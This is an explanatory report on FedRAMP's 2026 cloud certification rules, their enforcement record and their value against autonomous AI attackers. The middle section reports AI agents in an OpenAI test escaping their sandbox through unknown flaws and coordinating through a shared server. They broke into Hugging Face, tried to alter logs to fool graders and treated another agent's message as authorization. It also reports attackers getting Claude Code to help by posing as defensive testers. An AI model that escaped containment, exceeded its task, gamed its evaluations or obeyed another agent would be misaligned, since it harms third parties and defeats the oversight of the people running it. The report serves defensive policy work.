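# Cloud Security Certification as a Defense Against AI Attackers: FedRAMP, GovRAMP and Similar Schemes

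## What is a cloud authorization and who enforces it?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets the US government's security requirements for cloud services and decides which services meet them. A cloud service is computing that a company runs on its own machines and sells over the internet, from raw storage to finished applications such as email or a chatbot. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and technology management, created the program in 2011. Congress wrote it into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 and placed it in the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying. States, the military and other countries run comparable schemes.

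Agencies need a review because a cloud customer hands its information to machines it does not control. If every agency ran its own review, each would inspect the same product and the provider would answer the same questions dozens of times. FedRAMP has the work done once so that other agencies can reuse it. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), OMB memorandum M-24-15, reports hundreds of such reuses across more than 300 services. Under the memorandum, FedRAMP covers services that create, collect, process, store or maintain federal information on an agency's behalf, but not search engines, social media or systems that serve only one agency's operations.

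Because one rulebook covers so many providers, it could also be used to make them defend against AI systems that attack on their own. Four security terms come up often in that discussion. A vulnerability is a weakness that could help someone defeat a system's protections. The official definition in FedRAMP (2026) includes misconfigurations, weak credentials and gaps in required controls as well as software bugs. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day flaw is one that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, accounts and networks. FedRAMP's definitions cover only "vulnerability", so the plain-language meanings apply to the other three terms.

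### One service, from application to monitoring

FedRAMP certifies that a cloud service meets its rules. Each agency then decides whether to accept the risk of using the service, which is called an agency authorization, or authorization to operate. People who call a service "authorized by the government" usually confuse these two decisions. Until 2026 FedRAMP called its own decision an "authorization" as well. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says the program dropped the word because far too many people inside and outside government took it to mean that FedRAMP had accepted the risk on behalf of every agency.

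Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, recently became the first company to earn a Class C certification under the complete 2026 rules and the newer of FedRAMP's two routes (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Class C is roughly the old "moderate" level.

A provider in that position starts with a listing in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public catalog, and then applies in its own name. FedRAMP's certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026) no longer let assessors file applications for their clients, because nobody could tell who was responsible for the contents. The application comes with a package containing an overview of the service, a "Security Decision Record" of how the provider meets each requirement and why, and a real or sample copy of the report that customers will get after certification. The provider must have checked the package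 against the running service within the previous seven days.

For Class B and above, the provider also hires and pays an independent assessor from the firms that FedRAMP recognizes, which creates a conflict of interest. The assessment must be less than three months old. An assessor may update an older one by reviewing what has changed since, but after nine months the provider needs a new one. FedRAMP itself makes the final assessment and the decision.

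Certification alone does not clear an agency to use the service. FedRAMP's rules for agencies (FedRAMP, 2026) require each agency to authorize the system that will include the service, review the provider's configuration guide and set the relevant security settings, and send FedRAMP a copy of the signed authorization letter. According to Will, the agencies that can now use Perplexity's enterprise product are GSA and the Department of Agriculture. Any other agency would have to sign its own letter first.

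The next step is continuous monitoring, which a provider must keep up or lose its certification. The provider sends customers regular reports, holds quarterly review meetings, reports incidents and undergoes a new independent assessment every year. FedRAMP has renamed most of this "ongoing certification" because, FedRAMP says, "continuous monitoring" had come to mean little more than vulnerability scans.

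### Who can compel whom

Enforcement powers over cloud security are divided, and most of them bind agencies rather than providers, so no single official can order a cloud company to secure its product.

Congress has set legal duties for both agencies and the officials who run FedRAMP. *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires agency heads to check whether a service already has a FedRAMP authorization before starting a new one, and to reuse the existing assessment as far as practicable. These provisions lapse in December 2027 unless Congress renews them. Congress also directed OMB to define which services FedRAMP covers and to require agencies to obtain FedRAMP authorization for them, which OMB did in M-24-15. OMB also appoints the FedRAMP Board, which has up to seven senior officials from GSA, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and other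 agencies. The Board sets requirements and guidelines for authorizations, but Young did not expect it to take part in approving individual packages.

GSA, which runs FedRAMP day to day, has the most direct power over providers because it can refuse or revoke certification. Short of that, it can demand corrective action, notify every affected agency of a serious vulnerability, or post an unresolved concern on the Marketplace, where future customers will see it. With the Board's approval, it can also open a special review of a certified service. Even at Class A, the entry level, FedRAMP requires providers to keep a security inbox and complete the required actions sent there. These powers work only on companies that want federal customers. A provider that finds the rules too costly can leave, and FedRAMP only recommends that it give 120 days' notice.

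The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding directives to federal civilian agencies. These directives generally reach a cloud provider indirectly, through FedRAMP's rules or a customer's contract, because the provider is not an agency and its product is usually not a federal information system in the legal sense. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, the laws and policies for such systems do not apply to a commercial cloud service unless the government built it or a contract has the provider run it on the government's behalf. M-24-15 tells FedRAMP to maintain procedures for responding to CISA's directives. FedRAMP's 2026 rules, for example, take their definition of a "known exploited vulnerability" from a CISA directive.

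An individual agency can decline to use a service or withdraw its authorization later, but it has limited power to require certification when buying. Under M-24-15, an agency may make certification a condition of winning a contract only if enough vendors qualify for real competition or a legal exception to competition applies. The Department of Veterans Affairs similarly reminded its suppliers in July 2026 that a vendor does not need an existing certification to win one of its cloud contracts (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

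### Rev5, 20x and the four classes

A provider can reach certification by two routes. The older one, Rev5, is named after revision 5 of SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The provider documents how it implements each control on a list. It can apply to FedRAMP directly or with a sponsor, an agency that has already completed its own authorization and sent FedRAMP the signed letter. The newer route, 20x, has no sponsors. The provider addresses a set of Key Security Indicators, each a short statement of a security outcome, and must keep showing that those outcomes hold. FedRAMP says Rev5 relies mainly on documented plans and 20x on measured outcomes.

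The requirements for limiting network traffic show how Rev5 and 20x differ. Rev5 covers this in control SC-07, "Boundary Protection". A Class B provider must address only that control, while a Class C provider must also address seven enhancements to it, including "Deny by Default — Allow by Exception", "Route Traffic to Authenticated Proxy Servers" and "Fail Secure". The 20x counterpart is a single indicator, KSI-CNA-RNT, "Restricting Network Traffic". At Class C, FedRAMP requires at least two automated methods that repeatedly check the indicator, and six months of results. A service too new to have six months of results must have the measurements in place and commit to supplying the results. An agency can learn from the Rev5 file which mechanisms the provider says it has, and from the 20x file whether traffic stayed restricted, though the provider set up those checks itself.

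The amount of proof rises with the class:

| Class | What FedRAMP presumes it adequate for | Fresh independent assessment when applying | 20x: automated checks per indicator | 20x: history of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing, public information, very few users | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| B | Most low-impact agency systems | Required | 1, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | Required | 2, required | 6 months, required |
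| D | Most systems at any impact level | Required | 4, required | 18 months, required |

"Impact" here means how much harm a breach of the agency's own system would do. With extra safeguards, an agency may also use a Class B or C service in some more sensitive systems. A Class A applicant relies on an outside review from the past 12 months, which can be a FedRAMP Rev5 review, a review under GovRAMP (the counterpart for states), or a SOC 2 Type II report (a common private-sector security audit). Agencies should not use a Class A service for more than a year unless its provider is working toward a higher class.

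FedRAMP warns that the class letters measure how much assurance a provider supplies, not how well it protects anything. It adds that many companies with world-class security choose only Class A or B to keep their government prices near their commercial ones. The warning is fair for 20x, where the higher classes mostly add evidence. It fits Rev5 less well, because the list of controls grows with each class and includes "deny by default" only from Class C up. Under either system, an agency cannot tell from a provider's class how well it would resist AI attackers.

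FedRAMP is phasing out Rev5. It will accept no new Rev5 certifications after June 11, 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028. Few services have been certified under the replacement, 20x. At the start of November 2026, Will counted seven 20x certifications at Class A and one at Class C (Perplexity's) under the full rules, with none yet at Class B or D. Another 12 at Class B and more than a dozen at Class C, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, dated from the pilot phase. Nearly 100 more products had started the process. For the next few years, a rule meant to change how most certified services defend themselves will therefore have to work under Rev5 as well as 20x.

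### How FedRAMP makes a rule

FedRAMP usually begins with a request for comment, a numbered proposal that anyone can respond to. A notice of the outcome follows, and the result goes into the rulebook. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 were the first time FedRAMP had gathered its requirements into one authoritative ruleset, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. They moved quickly. FedRAMP proposed a batch of Rev5 changes in late April, opened a public preview of the whole rulebook on May 4, announced the outcome on June 16 and issued the final text on June 24. The rules took effect on July 4, although most of them do not bind Rev5 providers until 2027. (The vulnerability rules, mandatory from December 7, 2026, are an exception.)

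The rules received less scrutiny because FedRAMP moved quickly. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) gives the decisions but doesn't break down the comments or reply to them. The preview was also incomplete. FedRAMP listed the rules for independent assessment plans, assessment reports and the Security Decision Record as still empty. Some of what the preview did contain changed before the final text. In May, FedRAMP (2026) wrote that agencies MUST review each of a provider's regular reports, but in June it changed MUST to SHOULD.

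The capitalized words have fixed meanings, which FedRAMP borrowed from internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. According to FedRAMP, failing to follow such a rule is itself a vulnerability and may lead to corrective action or denial of certification. A provider can depart from a SHOULD for valid reasons, but it has to weigh the consequences and explain its decision in its security documentation, where customers can read it. MAY means the action is optional.

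Even a rule marked MUST can be loose about timing. Many rules require providers to do something "persistently", which FedRAMP defines as repeatedly over a long period, possibly at irregular intervals. In its guidance, FedRAMP accepts that one provider might do such a task once a year, but warns that it will look bad next to a provider that has automated the task to run every three hours. Where the rules do set a maximum time, FedRAMP calls using all of it the "worst case lazy approach". It is counting on embarrassment and competition to make providers act sooner and more often than the rules require.

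FedRAMP intends to revise the rules every year, but it has also said that the 2026 edition will stay valid until the end of 2028, MeriTalk reported. This predictability helps providers plan, but a requirement drafted in the spring of 2026 may still be in force two and a half years later, which is a long time in AI.

### The presumption of adequacy

Under section 3613(e) of title 44, agencies must presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for their own authorization, so that they can reuse it instead of repeating the review. Under the statute, agencies remain responsible for meeting federal information security law, and an agency head may still determine that there is a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond FedRAMP's. M-24-15 adds that the presumption lasts only while the provider keeps up its continuous monitoring. It also repeats the statute's exception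 for an agency that finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient" and documents why.

FedRAMP has turned the presumption into rules that have bound agencies since July 4, 2026. An agency must not demand information or materials beyond what FedRAMP requires unless its head or a delegate determines that there is a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. An agency must meet the same condition to prefer one route over the other. It therefore cannot require 20x just because it suspects that 20x's automated evidence would give earlier warning of an AI-run intrusion.

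The May preview of the first rule barred agencies from placing additional "security requirements" on certified services. The final version keeps the title "No Additional Security Requirements" but bars additional "information or materials". Read literally, it lets an agency ask a provider to patch faster but not ask for proof that it did. FedRAMP probably didn't intend this, since the statute refers to a need for extra security requirements, and under another new rule agencies MUST allow certified services to follow FedRAMP's rules. A cautious agency lawyer would likely treat both kinds of demand as needing the agency head's signature.

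Under this arrangement the central rule tends to become a maximum as well as a minimum, because providers have to meet it and customers may not easily ask for more. For years FedRAMP assigned specific values to many Rev5 controls, such as how often a provider must perform some task. In its June notice, FedRAMP concluded that such a minimum "also effectively establishes a ceiling", because almost no provider tries to exceed the assigned value in its security plan. If the value is 30 days, almost every provider promises 30 days, even one whose commercial product does the same task daily.

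This is an administrator's judgment, given without figures, and it concerns what providers put in writing more than what they do. A company that promises to act within 30 days but acts daily is no less safe for promising less. The ceiling does harm when a provider could do better at some expense but no customer has the right to require it.

FedRAMP responded by deleting most of the assigned values and having providers state their own, based on what they do in practice. This removes the maximum, but also much of the minimum. Whether providers improve depends on agencies comparing their answers and choosing the stronger service, which is hard when only one product does the job. If an agency is stuck with a slow provider, its head can sign a determination of need. Otherwise, the agency has to persuade FedRAMP to change the rule for everyone.

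## What do autonomous AI attackers change for cloud providers?

Less than three weeks after FedRAMP issued its 2026 rules, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose cloud platform hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. No person had told them to. The incident is fairly direct evidence of what an autonomous AI attacker can do to a cloud provider, and both companies published accounts of it.

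### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find a software flaw and write a working exploit for it. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and the other was a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. The models had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal server from which they could install software packages.

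Agents found previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They had also used the server as a message board, although OpenAI meant each run to be separate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

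The agents got into Hugging Face by using user credentials exposed on the internet and exploiting flaws in how the platform processed datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that handle datasets, took full control of at least one underlying machine, collected production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from the first worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one system) in under 13 hours, during a weekend.

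Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security data, and several signals together exposed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models or datasets. The company was still checking whether the attackers had reached customer data, and it did not yet know whose model was responsible.

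On July 19, OpenAI's own monitoring tool flagged odd use of credentials inside its network. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff connected the two incidents the next day, and OpenAI went public the day after. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August technical report describes several earlier missed chances. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On June 27 responders traced a network scan to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over the package server, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on these lapses. Monitoring had detected problems at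 least twice before the break-in, but nobody drew the right conclusion.

The two companies took different lessons from the incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", reported no effect on its customers' data and promised stronger isolation and monitoring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that no single company working in secret could solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI. His argument fits a company built on sharing models, but he also had a practical reason for it. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the malicious commands in its logs, so it had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run itself.

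In some ways the test conditions exaggerate the danger from ordinary AI products. Some agents had far more computing effort per task than OpenAI's customers can buy. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, but a criminal running a downloaded model would not use those controls. A Hugging Face employee also told Fortune (2026) that the agents had marked every destructive cloud command as a simulation, so that it changed nothing. An attacker who wanted to do damage would not have done this.

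### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Ten months earlier, people had deliberately used a commercial model to carry out attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

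Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, set up the campaign, and got Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. After that, they mostly approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and get in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

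The 80 to 90% figure is a share of effort, which Anthropic inferred from the speed and pattern of requests. It does not measure how often the AI could have succeeded alone. Claude reported having credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied mainly on ordinary open-source security tools and automated the work of using them on many targets at once.

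Labor matters because most of what an attacker tries fails. Fortune reported that most of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took against Hugging Face failed. A human team would run out of patience or staff long before trying that many. A failed attempt by an agent uses little computing, so a provider with many small weaknesses can no longer count on attackers giving up before they find a combination that works.

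### The warnings of fall 2026

By the fall, attackers no longer had to build such a system. ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July 2026, was meant for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. The operator sets a goal, and the software plans the steps, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses the next move. Attackers began using it within weeks. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), ARTEX was no longer on the code-hosting site GitHub after October 8, but a count through late November found 8,427 of its control consoles visible on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after October 8. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

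On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. It aimed its advice particularly at organizations that run online applications, cloud services and systems open to customers or suppliers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI named no victims and gave no count. CISA had said a few days earlier that it responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI tools, some of them at federal civilian agencies. CISA did not separate attempted attacks from successful ones, so neither warning can be used to estimate how often the attacks succeed.

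The Hacker News reported figures for two cases. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX after a compromise at the software supplier ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, the separate areas that customers have within a cloud service. They also took over identities belonging to ConnectWise applications and used them to enter customers' systems. In several of these attacks, the group gained privileged access to an organization's cloud less than three hours after its first move against that organization. The security company CrowdStrike tied another campaign to more than 200 targets. The attackers planted malware at nine of them, or less than 5%.

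Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also warned on November 24 of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' new speed, scale and low costs to the spread of these tools, together with cheap open models and the illegal resale of model access. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would lack. It also reports the NCSC's view that AI has not made established security practices obsolete, but that organizations that neglect the basics now have less room for error. CISA likewise concluded that the tools had changed the pace of attacks but not the technique.

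If attackers mostly use familiar weaknesses, a certification scheme that made providers apply standard defenses promptly would stop most of them. But the NCSC could only judge attacks that somebody had noticed and reported, and that sample probably leaves out the most skillful ones. At least one known attack, the break-in at Hugging Face, depended on previously unknown flaws.

The NCSC itself took a different tone a week later in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability, in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The two posts are compatible because the November post described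 what attackers were doing with cheap models, while the December post described what the strongest models could do in a test.

In an older forecast for the period up to 2027, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely and expected skilled people to remain involved. That still describes the criminal and state campaigns that investigators have documented, in which people chose the targets, but it does not fit the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody chose the target.

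### How long does a provider have?

Security researchers use "time to exploit" for the interval between a flaw's publication and the first known attack that uses it. Some analysts measure from the release of a fix instead, and the interval ends only when someone notices an attack. Zero-day flaws have a time to exploit of zero or less, so the average depends heavily on whether analysts include them.

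Jones (2026), who heads threat intelligence at the security company Darktrace, writes that exploitation often begins before a flaw has an identifier in the public catalog of vulnerabilities or a place on CISA's list of known exploited ones. Darktrace sells tools for detecting unfamiliar attacks, and "often" is not a measured rate. The claim is still plausible, and the July incident involved both unpublished and published flaws. The agents used zero-day flaws to get out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face, and a patching deadline that starts at publication could not have prevented that. On July 19, they also found a machine at OpenAI with a recent, already published Linux flaw, which a prompt patch would have fixed. They fetched an existing exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine.

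The 2026 cases are more informative about how long a defender has once an attack begins, which was under three hours in Microsoft's fastest examples and under 13 hours at Hugging Face. These are striking cases rather than averages, but in both the attacker would have finished before even a one-day patching deadline passed.

### Attackers outside, agents inside

Providers also face risks from AI agents that they or their customers run inside the service. An agent that reads email and updates records for a government office needs an account and permissions. An attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in a message it will read, and it can also exceed its task even if no one attacks it.

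ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, expects such incidents to involve subtle manipulation that exploits an agent's broad, legitimate permissions. There may be no software flaw to patch or stolen password to cancel, and the log may show an approved account doing what it is allowed to do.

The July incident involved both problems. Hugging Face faced an outside intruder, while OpenAI had agents on its own machines that went beyond their task. OpenAI's research environment may lie outside the scope of any certification its products hold. One agent had concluded that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's real systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the message as authorization and went ahead. No outsider had hijacked it, but it accepted an instruction from a source with no right to give one, which is the same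 weakness a hijacker would use.

A provider can therefore handle one problem well and the other badly. Fast patching does little to reduce the risk from an agent with too many permissions, and strict limits on a provider's own agents will not fix a flaw in its public website.

### Three defenses

The case for faster patching rests on the fall warnings. Most of the attacks used weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and AI lets attackers try each one against more organizations sooner. Each day a known weakness stays unpatched is therefore more dangerous than it was when attackers worked through their targets by hand. A provider that cannot patch immediately can reduce the risk in other ways, for example by taking the affected system off the internet.

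Attackers can use zero-day flaws and stolen identities to get into even a perfectly patched provider, so providers also have to limit what an intruder can reach. Some of these limits held in the July incident. Agents took over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, but Modal confirmed that they did not break the isolation between that customer and the rest of the platform. At Hugging Face, one GPT-5.6 agent obtained a worker's temporary credentials and tried to read the cluster's stored secrets, but the credentials did not permit it. At OpenAI, however, many separate test runs shared one credential for the package server, and agents used it to obtain administrator rights. The technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal, on the assumption that a capable agent may defeat any one of them.

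Limits also give defenders more time to respond, which matters when an intrusion takes three hours and the person on call is asleep. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organizations to contain AI attacks automatically but still have a person approve payments. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

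After a break-in, the provider has to find out what the attacker touched. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI tools to turn it into a timeline in hours, work that would usually have taken days. The tools also separated real damage from decoy activity and identified the credentials that the company had to replace. If the log had been incomplete, the company would have had to guess at what was missing. Records also linked Hugging Face's investigation to OpenAI's. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own evidence.

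The agents' behavior suggests two further requirements. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to fool the automated graders, though the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors used. A provider should therefore keep its records where the agents being recorded cannot change them. Several agents can also share one credential, as they did at OpenAI, so a log that names only the account may not show which agent acted or on whose instruction.

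## How well has FedRAMP kept insecure services out?

FedRAMP can push providers toward faster patching, tighter limits on intruders and better logs only if it is willing to reject those that fall short. Its record under the older rules is mixed. The process has made some providers improve their systems, but FedRAMP also certified one of Microsoft's largest government products after its own reviewers said they could not vouch for the product's security. Agencies have also often used services that FedRAMP never certified.

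### Microsoft's GCC High

GCC High is a version of Office 365, Microsoft's email and document suite, for agencies and contractors that handle sensitive government data. Microsoft wanted it certified at the "high" level, roughly today's Class D. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica article, reconstructs the review from internal documents, meeting minutes and interviews, some with anonymous officials.

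FedRAMP's small staff could not keep up with applications, so many agencies reviewed products themselves against FedRAMP's standards and sent in the results. The Justice Department did this with GCC High. An assessor examined the product and the department did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP began its review that April, after a major customer had already committed to the product.

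The reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which trace how data moves between servers and where the provider encrypts and decrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit, and an intruder who reaches a point where the data is unencrypted can read it. Microsoft said drawing these diagrams for every service in GCC High was too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to start with email alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption happen. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this detail, but that they never moved on from email to Microsoft's other services.

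John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison with FedRAMP, blamed the lack of a diagram standard, which meant reviewers could always find something missing. His complaint has some merit, though FedRAMP did eventually give Microsoft a template showing the detail it expected. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said instead that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which rest on decades-old code. If they are right, Microsoft may not have had complete information to give, which is more worrying than a reluctance to share it.

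In October 2023 Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review and told Microsoft that it would have to start over. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but they still could not see which data flows were encrypted. A few months earlier, Chinese state hackers had stolen officials' email from GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had certified. A call from the White House about the theft had convinced Conrad that he would have support for standing firm.

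Microsoft instead turned to its customer, the Justice Department. According to a department official, Bergin urged the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting in December 2023, Rogers sat beside Bergin and criticized FedRAMP's work, while he argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the department's and the assessor's existing findings. Rogers stands by her evaluation. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the job was unconnected to her decisions on GCC High.

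In late 2024, reviewers of Microsoft's GCC High still reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP certified it anyway on December 26, 2024, according to *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (Salmon, 2024), a Microsoft post that the company later updated. The certification came with what ProPublica called a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies, in a passage that *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces. ProPublica's reporting suggests that FedRAMP approved the product partly because it was already deeply embedded across government, as summarized in Slashdot's *Federal Cyber Experts Called Microsoft's Cloud 'a Pile of Shit'*. FedRAMP also lacked the resources to keep going, according to a ProPublica follow-up.

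Microsoft responded on the day the investigation appeared. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), who runs engineering for Office 365, called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". He wrote that the certification included plans of action and milestones, which are schedules for dealing with remaining problems. Such plans are standard practice, as he says, but they can only address problems that someone has identified. The reviewers had complained of problems they could not see, and Lorimer does not mention the diagrams.

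GSA defended FedRAMP by telling ProPublica that the program exists "to ensure agencies have sufficient information to make these risk decisions" and that it now has stronger oversight. By that standard, FedRAMP did its job by certifying the product with a warning. OMB had set a higher standard in its 2024 memorandum, M-24-15, which calls for a program that can analyze and validate providers' security claims.

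The episode does not prove that GCC High is insecure. The reviewers could not rule out that data traveled unencrypted, but they never established that it did. But they had grounds for suspicion. One told the Justice Department that whenever the team had managed to see inside one of Microsoft's black boxes, it had found an issue.

### Why a service already in use is hard to refuse

GCC High had customers before FedRAMP began its review and gained more during it, so refusing it would have disrupted the government more than refusing a company with no federal customers. Other agencies treated the Justice Department's authorization as a sign that the product met federal standards. Microsoft told customers that it had FedRAMP High "equivalency" and named the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice among the agencies using the product. Defense contractors such as Boeing bought it too, because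 the Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards. When the review stalled, some contractors worried that they were breaking their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask what was happening.

By 2024, a refusal would have immediately disrupted several departments and part of the defense industry. The benefit was uncertain because nobody knew whether the missing diagrams would have revealed a flaw. Each month of delay added customers and made refusal more disruptive, so delay helped Microsoft whether or not the company intended it.

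The officials also had personal stakes. Rogers had won praise for modernizing her department's technology, and without a FedRAMP decision she alone would have been answerable for a serious hack. Conrad expected FedRAMP to be blamed if attackers broke into any service it had certified. That gave FedRAMP a reason to be strict, but it was a small office facing a cabinet department and one of the government's largest suppliers.

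The 2026 rules deal with part of this problem. The 20x route has no sponsors, so a provider doesn't need a committed customer before FedRAMP looks at its product. But Rev5 applicants can still arrive with a sponsor until June 2027, and an agency that pilots a Class A service may find after a year that its staff depend on it. ProPublica sees the same risk in the government's recent AI deals, which offered agencies ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. Microsoft had earlier given agencies a free security upgrade, and many later paid for it because leaving would have been costly and awkward.

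The rules also leave FedRAMP in the same position when it considers revoking a certification. FedRAMP can credibly threaten to remove a small provider that patches too slowly. The threat is much weaker against a company that runs email for whole departments, and an AI attacker would find the most to steal from such a company. FedRAMP would probably have to rely on milder measures in that case, such as corrective action plans and public notices. It now has fewer people to carry out those measures, and it says it operates with "an absolute minimum of support staff".

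### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has examined agencies' cloud security several times, as have inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of individual agencies. According to Dudley and Burke, around the time Microsoft's GCC High reached FedRAMP, GAO found that some agencies' reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had certified many of the resulting packages despite missing details. FedRAMP responded by examining new packages more closely, which partly explains why Microsoft met more resistance than earlier applicants.

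Other reports concern what agencies did, and whether anyone could tell if the program was working:

| Auditor and date | What they examined | Finding | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA inspector general, March 2019 | FedRAMP's goals and objectives | Hard to tell whether the office was fulfilling its mission | Corrected |
| GAO, December 2019 | 24 agencies | 15 did not always use FedRAMP: one used 90 uncertified services, the other 14 a total of 157 | Nine agencies still reported using uncertified services in GAO's January 2024 report |
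| GAO, May 2023 | Four agencies, six security practices | No agency fully carried out all six | 26 of 35 recommendations carried out by April 2026 |
| GAO, September 2024 | Cloud-buying guidance at 24 agencies | 17 did not require a plan for fixing a provider's failures | 5 of 17 recommendations carried out by April 2026 |
| GAO, June 2026 | Eight systems at four agencies | Full continuous monitoring for three of the eight | 12 new recommendations |

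The number of agencies using uncertified services fell from 15 in GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) to nine in GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). This is encouraging, but the agencies reported these figures themselves and may not know everything their offices use. Agencies also used FedRAMP more over this period. Their authorizations of certified services rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, and by about another 60% by April 2023. GAO had recommended that OMB monitor whether agencies use the program, but OMB still had not fully done so in January 2024.

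GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the source for the last three rows, gives the most detail on monitoring. GAO chose the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, and examined two cloud systems at each. Transportation met every standard for both systems. Veterans Affairs could not show that it collected or reviewed audit logs for either system, although its own rules require this. The Small Business Administration had written plans for managing vulnerabilities but produced no evidence, such as a scan report, that it used any scanning tool. State could not show that it had read the security reports from one of its two providers.

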